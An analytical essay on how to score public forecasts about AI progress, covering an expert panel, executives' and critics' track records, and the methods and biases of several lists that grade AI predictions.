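For longer forecasts, the best baseline is probably the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey round held from April 20 to May 11, 2026. That round defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

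The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2039. Multiplying the 80 percent by the one-in-four chance gives a roughly 20 percent chance of agreement by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it happened.

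Executives have been far more confident. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers the panel's earlier rounds, reports that the vast majority of forecasts "fall far short of the warnings from AI lab leaders". Dan Schulman of Verizon expects "some form of AGI", a looser standard than the panel's, by March 2028 at the latest. Amodei said in March 2025 that he was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about four years.

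Because Amodei gave a number, a checker will be able to score him without guessing. Suppose he meant 75 percent and a typical panellist would have said 10 percent, which is probably too high given the panel's figure for 2039. If the prediction comes true by March 2029, Amodei outscores the panellist by 2.9 bits. If it doesn't, the panellist outscores him by 1.8. Amodei could gain more than he could lose because he would have been right when most experts were not.

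The panel can be wrong. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel therefore seems to have underestimated the pace of progress on that measure. This lends some support to the executives' shorter timelines, though the measure covers software tasks, not office work in general.

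Expertise may not help much in forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* followed 169 people who had made forecasts in 2022 about AI and other risks. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. An executive may have private information that neither group had, but would have to forecast more accurately than both groups to show it.

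Anthropic has compared its employees' expectations of AI with the public's, using an August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults and 1,334 staff (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026, a summary in Korean). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

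These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities, so a checker can't put 0.91 into the Brier formula. Even if each employee who expected the discovery was only 55 percent sure of it, the figure would still be 91 percent. The survey does show that Amodei's capability claims, which are extreme by the public's standard, are close to ordinary inside Anthropic. The staff know more about unreleased models, but they also share their employer's interests, so it is worth scoring him against both the staff and the public.

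Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of the link was very similar in the two groups. The groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, rather than about how that would affect jobs. Both could be wrong about the effect on jobs, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

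Managers' record of predicting AI job cuts is short and poor. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) found that 32 percent of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but only 14 percent reported reductions a year later. Now 39 percent expect cuts over the next year. If the same share of those expectations came true, about 17 percent would report reductions. This is a crude adjustment based on a single year, but 17 percent is a better baseline for an executive's job-loss claim than 39 percent.

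### Ed Zitron's forecasts of failure

A checker should hold sceptics' forecasts to the same standard. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, is one of the most widely cited critics of the AI industry. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

Zitron's clearest miss was about a forecast with a definite number and date. Google had predicted that Gemini, its AI assistant, would have 500 million users by the end of the year. Zitron called the number "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million.

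Zitron's remark in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company" is harder to score because he gave no deadline. Luu points out that Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit from $47 billion to $83 billion. That is strong evidence against Zitron's view that Meta could no longer grow, but Luu concedes that someone could argue Meta is dying and just hasn't died yet. Jim Farley's forecast about half of white-collar workers also has no deadline, so it would be unfair to count the Meta remark as a miss while leaving Farley's forecast open.

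Luu would put the confidence behind some of Zitron's wording at 99.9999 percent or more, which is a guess about what probability an insult implies. If Zitron's confidence in the Gemini forecast were 90 percent, he would get a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of −3.3 bits. At Luu's figure, he would get 1.00 and −19.9 bits. Zitron does badly at either confidence level, but the higher one makes his score six times worse only under the logarithmic method.

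Luu left out one forecast that critics often cite against Zitron, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so Zitron was right, but a company that spends more than it earns can hardly do anything else. Such near-certainties can make an average misleading. If a forecaster makes ten confident forecasts that all fail and 990 safe ones that all succeed, the average Brier score is about 0.01, which looks excellent. The safe forecasts don't improve a skill score if the rival used for comparison gets them right too. A rival who also said 50 percent on the ten hard questions would average 0.0025, so the forecaster's skill score would be −3, the same as without the 990 safe forecasts.

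Luu's review has limits. ChatGPT compiled the list of predictions, although Luu read the linked posts and rejected some of its interpretations. He was the only grader, he plainly found Zitron exasperating, and he thought the review almost certainly contained errors. After publishing it, he corrected one case where he had probably misidentified the OpenAI model Zitron meant. Anyone can still easily check the examples that rest on published figures. Luu has been as hard on optimists, and found in 2022 that well-known futurists were mostly wrong.

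According to Luu, Zitron later wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and then made fewer forecasts with dates. A forecaster who leaves out dates avoids further misses, but he can never show that he was right.

### Rodney Brooks grades himself

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He set out his rules in the first scorecard (Brooks, 2019). He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year, that some would happen no earlier than a certain year, and that others wouldn't happen before 2050. He used different colours for predictions that proved accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and left the original wording unchanged.

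Many readers thought Brooks was very pessimistic in 2018. Eight years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

How good his record looks depends on the baseline. Many of his predictions are that something will happen no earlier than a given year. Until that year, they match a forecast of "no change", so they can't show any skill against that baseline. They also aren't penalized if the stated year turns out to be much too early. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent, so the prediction is safe, but it would have been equally safe if he had written 2024, and it will stay correct even if the share doesn't reach 30 percent until 2060.

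Brooks's forecasts did far better than those of executives at the time. He has kept a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry leaders had made by 2017. Eighteen fell due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His caution looks valuable compared with what powerful people were confidently predicting, even though it looks trivial against a baseline of "no change."

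That count of zero relies on a strict definition, under which a car isn't driverless if remote staff sometimes help it. The same definition keeps one of his own predictions from counting as wrong. He had said that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco by the end of 2024. Brooks acknowledges that the service came eight years early, but says it isn't what people had been promised, because humans are still involved.

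Brooks didn't invent the condition after Waymo succeeded. In the 2019 scorecard he had already written, about a similar prediction, that driverless meant no human "even operating it remotely". Still, Waymo's staff mostly give instructions to a stuck car rather than steering it, and a passenger would probably say Brooks had been too pessimistic. An independent grader might well have marked his prediction as a miss.

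In mid-2026, Brooks retired the long tables and settled seven predictions before their dates arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He marked six "no earlier than" predictions as correct and said he had been too optimistic in the seventh, which predicted regular tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026. To his credit, he relaxed his definition of a driverless taxi for one of the six, which made his prediction easier to refute. He was probably right to settle all seven early, but a forecaster who does this should leave the grades open to revision until the dates have passed. Nineteen of the 2018 predictions remain open.

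### How graders change the result

A forecaster's accuracy score can depend heavily on who grades the predictions. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, cite an accuracy of 86 percent, which comes from his own assessment. Luu graded the same predictions and scored them at 7 percent.

No scoring formula can settle a disagreement like that, because every formula takes the outcomes as an input. Suppose Kurzweil had been 90 percent confident in each prediction. His average Brier score would be 0.12 by his own grading and 0.75 by Luu's. The first score would make him an excellent forecaster, and the second would make him far worse than someone who always says 50 percent. Readers can settle the question only by checking the predictions themselves, which few people do.

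The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes that easier. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. The authors grade their own predictions in the following edition, giving a reason for each verdict, and advise readers to treat the partial successes "with appropriate suspicion". A partial success is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for example by naming the right trend but the wrong company. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, the authors count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

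| Credit for a partial | All 69 predictions | The ten made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 20% |
| Half | 57% | 45% |
| Full | 67% | 70% |

Giving partial credit makes the forecasters' middling overall record somewhat better. It matters more for their ten predictions from 2025, changing the result from terrible to rather good, because half of those were graded partly correct, compared with 8 of the previous 59. The forecasters may have written more complicated predictions that year or become more generous graders.

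A cleaner solution is to split a prediction into parts before the outcome is known and judge each part separately, which avoids having to assign partial credit. Amodei's forecast could have been split into two claims, that AI would write most of the merged code at Anthropic by September 2025 and that it would write 90 percent of it by then. By Greenblatt's estimate, the first was a close call and the second a clear miss.

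The report also correctly says that a coin flip is the wrong baseline for its record. Someone who knew nothing about AI and bet against all 69 predictions would have won 36 times, or 52 percent, counting partials as failures, which is a higher hit rate than the report's. But most of the predictions were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. If such events normally happen one time in five, a baseline forecast of 20 percent for each prediction would have an average Brier score of 0.33. If the report had given each prediction a probability of 60 percent, its average would be 0.26, a skill score of about 0.2. Both percentages are invented, and readers can't calculate the true skill score because the report publishes neither its own probabilities nor anyone else's.

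### Measuring lateness

Many of the report's failed predictions were wrong only about the date. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That didn't happen, and the report counts the prediction as a miss because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". By 2022, though, chips were at the centre of American export controls.

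A Brier score at a single deadline is the same whether an event comes a month late or never comes. Someone deciding whether to train as a programmer needs to know the difference. The simplest remedy is to record lateness separately, as the time an event took divided by the time the forecaster allowed.

| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
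| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 20 years | More than 61 years | Over 3 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of merged code at Anthropic | 6 months | 14 to 18 months | 2.3 to 3 |
| Brooks, 2018: taxis without drivers, on a loose definition | At least 14 years | About 7 years | About 0.5 |

The second row has only a minimum because the event hasn't happened yet. Leaving out such cases would make forecasters' timing look more accurate than it is.

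A forecast that missed still counts as a miss when its ratio is low. Luu notes that futurists like to say that a quarter of what they predicted did happen and merely took "two to twenty times longer", and then treat this as having been right. An assessment should report both the verdict and how late the prediction was.

If forecasters give probabilities for several deadlines, the Brier score can account for lateness without a separate adjustment. In the example below, the threshold in Amodei's forecast is reached in month 16. The 65 percent comes from Greenblatt's reading of Amodei, and the other figures are invented.

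| Forecaster | By 6 months | By 12 | By 18 | By 24 | Brier score at 6 months | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it early | 65% | 85% | 95% | 98% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Expects it later | 25% | 55% | 80% | 90% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Expects it never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The person who thought it would never happen scores best at the first deadline but worst over all four deadlines. The person who expected it early does better overall, despite being badly wrong about the timing. Anyone who dismissed Amodei's forecast in September 2025 as impossible, and not just premature, should also be scored over several deadlines.

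Older forecasts of human-level AI offer much less to check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions since 1950 that gave a date. Of the 62 by experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence that experts prefer dates in that range. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, did not fit the data, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

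They also thought that chief executives would generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else. Few chief executives ran companies that built AI in 2012, so this may not apply to Amodei or Altman. Their explanation of why experts did badly is more useful. People become good at forecasting when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years to find out. Executives now give deadlines of six months, 18 months or five years, which are short enough for them to learn from their errors if they admit them.

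## How existing lists choose and grade their entries

Several websites list forecasts about AI and record how they turned out. Readers can learn little about forecasters' track records from the totals without knowing how each site chooses forecasts and who decides whether they came true.

Patrick Grady started the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions in 2026, according to The Living Library, an online digest. The AI Forecast Ledger grades about a dozen well-known forecasts. Keenable compiled *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* with its own research software. The fourth list is on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and covers Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving Teslas.

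| | The Archive | The Ledger | Keenable's list | Wikipedia's Musk list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes and grades it | Patrick Grady | Its makers; two AI models check verdicts | Research software | Volunteer editors |
| What gets in | Dated forecasts that failed, and prominent open ones | The "loudest" public predictions | Forecasts that had missed their deadlines by August 28, 2026 | Musk's forecasts about self-driving Teslas |
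| Corrections | On request | A dated history for each entry | New versions of the list | Anyone can edit |
| Latest total | 34 records in late October 2026 | 1 hit, 4 misses and 6 open on September 4, 2026 | 44 misses | 2 met, 28 not met, 4 without a clear verdict, 3 open |
| Can it record a success? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### Lists that only failures can join

Grady's *Methodology & scope* for The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions requires that the speaker have an identifiable role in AI, that the forecast name a year or a short window, and that the quotation have a primary or widely cited source. A record is "closed" if the forecast has failed or the speaker has retracted it. Prominent forecasts that aren't due yet can be included as "open".

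The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has no status for a forecast that came true. It lists Dario Amodei's job-loss forecast as open until 2030. If AI pushed American unemployment to 12 percent in 2029, Grady would have to leave the record open forever, delete it or change his rules.

This is an extreme case of selection bias, the distortion that arises when the choice of entries depends on how they turned out. Suppose executives make 100 dated forecasts and 60 come true. The Archive could list the 40 failures and none of the successes, and it would look the same if executives had made only 40 forecasts and all were wrong. Readers therefore can't work out a success rate from the Archive, or from Keenable's list. The claim in Keenable's headline that "the loudest forecasters missed again and again" may be true, but the list doesn't show how often they were right.

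Grady writes that the Archive's purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication", and it is useful as a collection of old quotations. Its title is harder to defend, because it calls forecasts by Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, "incorrect" before they are due. The list also has no place for correct forecasts, which fits poorly with the site's address, a pun on the boy who cried wolf, because the wolf does come at the end of that fable.

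Keenable reports that only two of its 44 statements were too pessimistic about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that computers could play competent chess, and Rodney Brooks expected the press to be declaring the deep-learning era over by 2020. This count is not strong evidence that people expect AI too soon, because a statement needs a missed deadline to be included, and people who think AI will never do something rarely give one. Some pessimists do give dates, and Ed Zitron's failed forecast about Gemini's users seems to qualify for the list.

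A list can easily record both correct and incorrect predictions. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* grades the AI critic Gary Marcus "correct" for predicting that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks by the end of 2025, and it marks several optimists wrong.

### What one hit in five can show

AI Forecast Ledger also records successes. On September 4, 2026, it listed 11 forecasts, five of them resolved, and reported that one of the five, or 20 percent, had come true.

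We can't conclude much from five forecasts. If half of all such forecasts came true, a random sample of five would contain no more than one hit about 19 percent of the time. If one in ten came true, it would contain at least one hit about 41 percent of the time. For one hit in five, a standard small-sample formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 62 percent for the true rate.

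Even that range is valid only for a random sample, and the Ledger lists the "loudest" predictions. It probably leaves out cautious forecasts that came true without attracting attention. The hit rate could also rise over time, because forecasts with short deadlines come due first and may be the most likely to miss. The six forecasts still open include the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 and one by Hassabis that AGI is five to ten years away.

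The one hit belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, not to an executive. He had a bet with another researcher, Paul Christiano, about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. When the two men discussed the question in 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance at "at least 16%", and Christiano later settled on 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's by about one bit, which is a real success, but he had not predicted that an AI would probably win. The Ledger's tally still counts his hit the same as a confident forecast.

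The four misses are Hinton's forecast about radiologists and one forecast each by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, so the executives got none of their three right. Even if half of executives' forecasts came true, three out of three would miss one time in eight. Altman's is also a doubtful miss, because he wrote only that AI agents "may" enter the workforce in 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger sorts open forecasts into "on track" and "pending". It has no label for a forecast that is falling behind, so the only interim verdict it can give is a favorable one. On August 15 it showed one forecast as on track, and three weeks later it showed three. The Ledger leaves these out of its hit rate, which is sensible.

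### Who decides the verdict

The Ledger publishes a resolution criterion for each forecast and links to archived evidence. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, then check the verdicts "blind", presumably without being told what they were. Grok comes from Musk's company xAI, and Musk is on the list. DeepSeek competes with the companies that Amodei and Altman run. An impartial checker would be better, but there is no sign that Grok has helped Musk, whose forecast the Ledger marks as missed.

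A more serious limitation is that the models seem to check only whether the evidence meets the criterion. Both graded Hinton's forecast as a miss, but the criterion was headcount, which is a poor measure of how well AI reads scans. Adding more models wouldn't have fixed that, because they would all have used the same criterion.

Keenable says its software went through 5,747 pages in 8 minutes and 12 seconds to make an early version of the list, and some of the evidence is correspondingly thin. For the outcome of Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis by 2020, Keenable records only a sentence saying that his promise "hasn't fared much better". For Amodei's forecast about code, it gives 25 to 30 percent as the most generous public figure for major technology companies, but Ryan Greenblatt and Amodei had both publicly given much higher figures for Anthropic. Both verdicts are right on any natural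 reading, but the evidence Keenable offers isn't enough to show that.

Keenable discloses doubts about its entries better than the other three lists do. It defines "high" confidence as a concrete deadline and a clear outcome, "medium" as wording or scope that needs care, and "low" as a vague measure or a debatable assessment. Its notes say that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a probability instead of a firm date, and that the chess player David Levy won his original wager against computers and is listed only for later bets that he lost. Marc Benioff's figure of a billion AI agents by the end of 2025 was a company target. But each doubtful entry still counts toward the total of 44, and most people who repeat that number will leave out the notes.

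Grady's rule that a forecast must name a year or a short window is good, but he doesn't always follow it. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gives this a deadline of 2021, which Ng never mentioned, and marks it false. It also treats goals as forecasts. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said in 2015 that his team was "committed" to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence. The archive lists this as a failed prediction about AGI.

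The quotations need checking too. The Archive prints Amodei's job-loss forecast in quotation marks, but the sentence is a paraphrase by Axios.

The journalist Kevin Roose wrote in 2025 that an AI company would claim to have created AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027". The Archive mistakenly gives 2026 as the target year, although it uses the latest date, 2031, for Hassabis, who said "around 2030, plus or minus a year". If Grady closes Roose's record in January, a few weeks from now, he will be a year early and could reach the wrong verdict.

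### Corrections and missing entries

The Ledger has the best system for correcting errors, because each entry has a dated history. It added Hinton's forecast on June 24, 2026, withdrew the grade a day later to check it again, and marked the forecast wrong on July 2. The history also shows a review on August 17 that made the entry worse. The main evidence had been a count of American radiologists up to 2023. The review replaced it as the main evidence with a projection of how many there will be by 2055, which is labeled a "measured point". The older count is still among the links, but a projection published in 2025 can't show what had happened by 2021.

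AI Forecast Ledger also has a news page, *The Wire* (2026), which links new reports to the forecasts they might affect. In October it linked Amodei's forecast about code to a report that Anthropic was merging over 30,000 code changes a day in September, up from about 2,500 in May. The increase doesn't show what share of the code AI wrote, so the page is right to label such items as news and not as graded evidence.

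Entries can also disappear. The Ledger had 12 forecasts on August 15, including one called "Agents earn revenue" that was due in 2026. That forecast was gone by September 4. Its removal didn't change the hit rate because it was still open, and the makers may have had a good reason, such as a criterion that nobody could apply. But makers who can drop a forecast shortly before its deadline can also drop the ones whose results they expect to dislike. The Archive shrank too, from 37 records in July, as The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions showed, to 34 in late October. Grady invites corrections to misattributed quotations, but his published rules don't promise a log of removals. The State of AI Report's stricter policy is never to edit a prediction after publication or quietly revise a verdict.

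Keenable has published at least four versions of its list under the same main title, with 6, 23, 29 and 44 entries. Musk's share of the entries varies between versions, although his record did not change. He made half of the statements in the shortest version, three of six. The next two versions allow one entry per person, so he can have at most one in each. In the longest he has six of 44, or 14 percent.

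The longest version counts every statement, so people who repeat themselves have more weight in it. Nine people account for 23 of its 44 rows. This is a fair way to count missed deadlines, but it doesn't compare people well because Keenable doesn't count how many forecasts each person made. Someone who missed six of 60 forecasts would look six times worse than someone who missed their only one.

### Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars

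Wikipedia's list is the easiest of the four to check. Each entry gives the forecast's date, its deadline and a quotation, with a footnote that usually leads to an interview, a news report or an investor call transcript. By early December 2026 the list held 37 forecasts, made between September 2013 and January 2026.

Editors had marked 28 of the list's predictions "No", but some of these repeat the same error. Five were due in 2019, including one from that February about which Musk said, "That is not a question mark." All five failed because Teslas still couldn't drive themselves. The list is strong evidence that Musk was repeatedly too optimistic about one project, and that missing a deadline didn't make him more cautious about the next. It is much weaker evidence about his forecasts on other subjects.

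Some verdicts are odd. In January 2024 Musk said other carmakers should be asking to license Tesla's software, and that this would become obvious "probably this year". Editors marked that "No" and added a footnote about whose beliefs he meant. Only two forecasts are marked "Yes". The first was that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by June 28, 2025. A car did make the trip, about 15 miles, but the claim that nobody helped it remotely comes from Musk. The second was that production of the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, would start in April 2026. Production did start then, but very slowly.

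Tesla now has a driverless taxi service, so the long run of "No" verdicts needs careful reading. The service opened in Austin on June 22, 2025, with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers there without an employee on board. By late November it offered such rides in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, though mostly in small parts of them. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers.

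The Austin launch is one case where two lists disagree. In January 2025, Musk promised that Tesla would launch "unsupervised" self-driving as a paid service in Austin that June. Wikipedia's editors wrote that the service launched with a safety monitor, but did not say whether the prediction came true. Keenable counts the launch as a miss, which is the better verdict because an employee sitting beside an emergency stop button is supervising the car.

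The verdicts don't show by how much a prediction missed its deadline. In September 2025 Musk said there should be no safety driver by the end of the year, and he missed by about three weeks, at least for some of the cars in Austin. That prediction gets the same "No" as his January 2016 forecast that within two years an owner could summon a Tesla from across the country.

In April 2019 he made his best-known forecast, that Tesla would have driverless taxis the next year, and "over a million" of them. "No" is the right verdict on both parts, but the two misses are very different. The first part came true in January 2026, after 81 months instead of 20. The second is still nowhere near true. On December 4, 2026, Texas had 1,958 Teslas registered for driverless use, about 0.2 percent of a million, and not all of them were carrying passengers.

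Three forecasts were still open in early December 2026. Musk had said in April 2025 that millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026, and in January 2026 that Tesla would have fully autonomous vehicles in "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year. Both were almost certain to fail, because Tesla had reached eight metropolitan areas with less than a month left. The third forecast, that owners could add their own cars to the taxi fleet in 2026, was also likely to fail, because Tesla said in October that this would happen in 2027.

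### One forecast on three lists

On March 13, 2024, Musk wrote on X that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions closed this as incorrect, the Ledger marks it "missed", and Keenable counts it as a miss with lower confidence because the measure is ambiguous. The verdict is reasonable, because even in late 2026 the best models were failing to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, so AI can hardly have been better than every person at every mental task in 2025.

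The lists differ in how they treat the uncertainty. The Ledger's short title for the forecast, "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025", leaves out "probably". Musk hedged again the next month, beginning with "My guess", as quoted in Morris (2024), *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. If "probably" means 75 percent, as it did on Sherman Kent's scale, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.56, but without the hedge it would get 1. None of the three lists gives a score, so their totals count a hedged miss as much as an unhedged one.

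Three matching verdicts are also weaker evidence than they would be if the lists were independent. Keenable cites the Archive for the outcome of Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The Archive's entry mistakenly judges that forecast by headcount, and Keenable's entry repeats the mistake.

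## Designing a list that is fair to the people on it

A public list of executives' forecasts is fair if its compilers apply the same rules to everyone, record successes as readily as failures, grade the words the speaker used and publish the speaker's reply. Compilers can easily break these rules without meaning to. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), for example, would mark a forecast of "AGI by 2025" wrong, but it doesn't penalise "cautious underestimates" of AI unless they were clearly wrong about the direction. It therefore counts the same kind of error against optimists but not against sceptics.

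### Two ways a total can mislead

Suppose an executive makes ten dated forecasts and four come true. A compiler who collects only known failures will list the other six, so the executive will appear to have been wrong every time. Checking the entries one by one won't reveal the problem, because each can be accurate.

Selection bias is usually milder than that, but it can still be large. If 40 of a group of executives' 100 forecasts come true, and people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, a compiler who relies on what people remember will find 30 failures and four successes, for an apparent hit rate of about 12 percent instead of 40.

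A total can also mislead if it is taken too early. Suppose four of 12 forecasts fall due in the first year and one comes true, a hit rate of 25 percent. If six of the other eight come true later, the final hit rate is 58 percent. This can happen because short deadlines are harder to meet. Someone who predicts the same event by 2027 and by 2030 can miss the first deadline and meet the second. It can also happen by chance. Even if deadlines had nothing to do with accuracy, four forecasts picked at random from those 12 would include at most one hit about 15 percent of the time. AI Forecast Ledger showed a 20 percent hit rate in September, which would rise to 45 percent if four of its six open forecasts came true.

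Early totals can also be too flattering. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date can come true early, but it can't fail until the date has passed. Suppose ten forecasts fall due in five years and five of them will come true, two within the first two years. After two years, a list that counts each forecast as soon as it is resolved would show two hits out of two, or 100 percent.

To avoid this, the compilers can announce a hit at once but leave it out of the hit rate until its original deadline. They should also print the number of open forecasts beside every total. This matters most for long projects like that of Brooks, whose predictions run to 2050 and who first graded them after one year.

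### Deciding what goes on the list

The best protection against selection bias is a sampling frame, a written list of the people and places that entries will come from. The compilers fix it before they know how any forecast turned out, then record every dated forecast they find within it.

Researchers have done this for political commentators. Hamilton College's *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study* describes how five students and a professor, P. Gary Wyckoff, tested 472 predictions that 26 people made between September 2007 and December 2008. According to the group's summary, quoted by Blackman (2011) in *Study*, all 26 wrote columns in major newspapers or appeared on the three main Sunday television news shows. Because the group sampled from named outlets over a fixed period, a forecast didn't have to be famous, or wrong, to be included.

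A list of executives' predictions could cover the heads of the ten largest AI developers and the ten largest private employers on a given date. It could draw on their companies' quarterly earnings calls, where executives answer analysts' questions, and on a named set of podcasts and conferences. Leaving out social media would exclude many of Elon Musk's forecasts on X, while including it would give him far more entries than an executive who rarely posts. Including it is better, as long as nobody compares people by their number of misses.

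The choice of people needs a rule too. One reader of the forum post *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* suggested that the author pick people "in some random-ish way". The reader admitted that they would name the AI critic Gary Marcus only because they disagreed with him and thought his record would look bad.

Another forum post, *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, proposes a site where anyone could submit an expert's forecast for a moderator to approve. It would include people who never agreed to have their forecasts scored, as a list of executives must. Public submissions would also turn up remarks that the compilers missed. But people are more likely to submit a forecast once it has failed, so the compilers should accept only forecasts that appeared in sources in the frame and were submitted within a month or so of being made.

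The list's compilers should also count undated forecasts, without grading them. Readers could then see, for example, that an executive whose two graded predictions both came true had made 30 others that nobody can check.

### Writing criteria and grading

Graders should write the resolution criterion soon after the forecast and name a second source of evidence in case the first fails. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. An expert who checked 100 of them found three that nobody could answer. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the required source didn't publish the figure for the other two. Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, has had to annul about 8 percent of them. Compilers of a list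 of executives' forecasts should expect to annul at least that share, because they can't reword what someone said in an interview.

Two people should then grade each forecast without seeing each other's grades, and a third should settle disagreements. Volunteers did something similar for *Assessing Kurzweil*, which broke the predictions in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Each grader worked through them in a different random order, so that the statements at the end of the book wouldn't all be graded by tired people or left ungraded. Only nine of the 18 volunteers did any grading, so a list that has to last for years probably can't depend on volunteers.

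The Kurzweil graders could also call a statement impossible to decide, and they consistently did so for slightly more than 10 percent of statements. Without that option, graders would have to count doubtful cases as hits or misses. Based on the results, the project's organiser called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment", which is a good reason not to let executives grade themselves.

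The compilers should publish how often the graders agreed, corrected for chance, because the raw percentage can make grading look much more consistent than it is. Suppose two graders each mark 80 of 100 forecasts false and 20 true. If they did so at random, they would still agree on about 68. If they actually agree on 84, they are halfway between 68 and perfect agreement, so their score on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0.5.

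Finally, each entry needs a baseline from the time of the forecast. The compilers could post a matching question on a public forecasting site on the day they add the entry.

### Repeats, revisions and replies

Suppose an executive says every January that a product will arrive within the year, and it arrives in the third year. Counting each forecast separately gives one hit in three. Counting only the first gives a miss, and counting only the last gives a hit. One fair solution is to grade all three but weight each as a third of a forecast, so the executive gets a third of a hit. A forecast repeated with the same deadline at five conferences in a month should count as one entry.

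A revised forecast shouldn't replace the original. If an executive predicts something for June and says in May that it will happen in December, the June forecast still fails in June, and the list adds the December forecast as a linked entry.

The right of reply is most useful before anyone knows the outcome. The compilers would send the speaker the quotation and the draft criterion, allow 30 days for a reply, and publish it unedited. If someone had asked Dario Amodei in April 2025 whose code he meant when he said AI would write 90 percent of it, he would have had to choose while he could still turn out to be wrong. "Some teams at Anthropic" would have been an embarrassingly modest answer at the time. After the deadline, a speaker should still be able to dispute the evidence or add an explanation, but should not be able to change the criterion.

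When the compilers correct an entry, they should leave the old version visible and give the date and the reason. If they remove an entry, they should keep its title on the page and give the reason.

### How much of the work software can do

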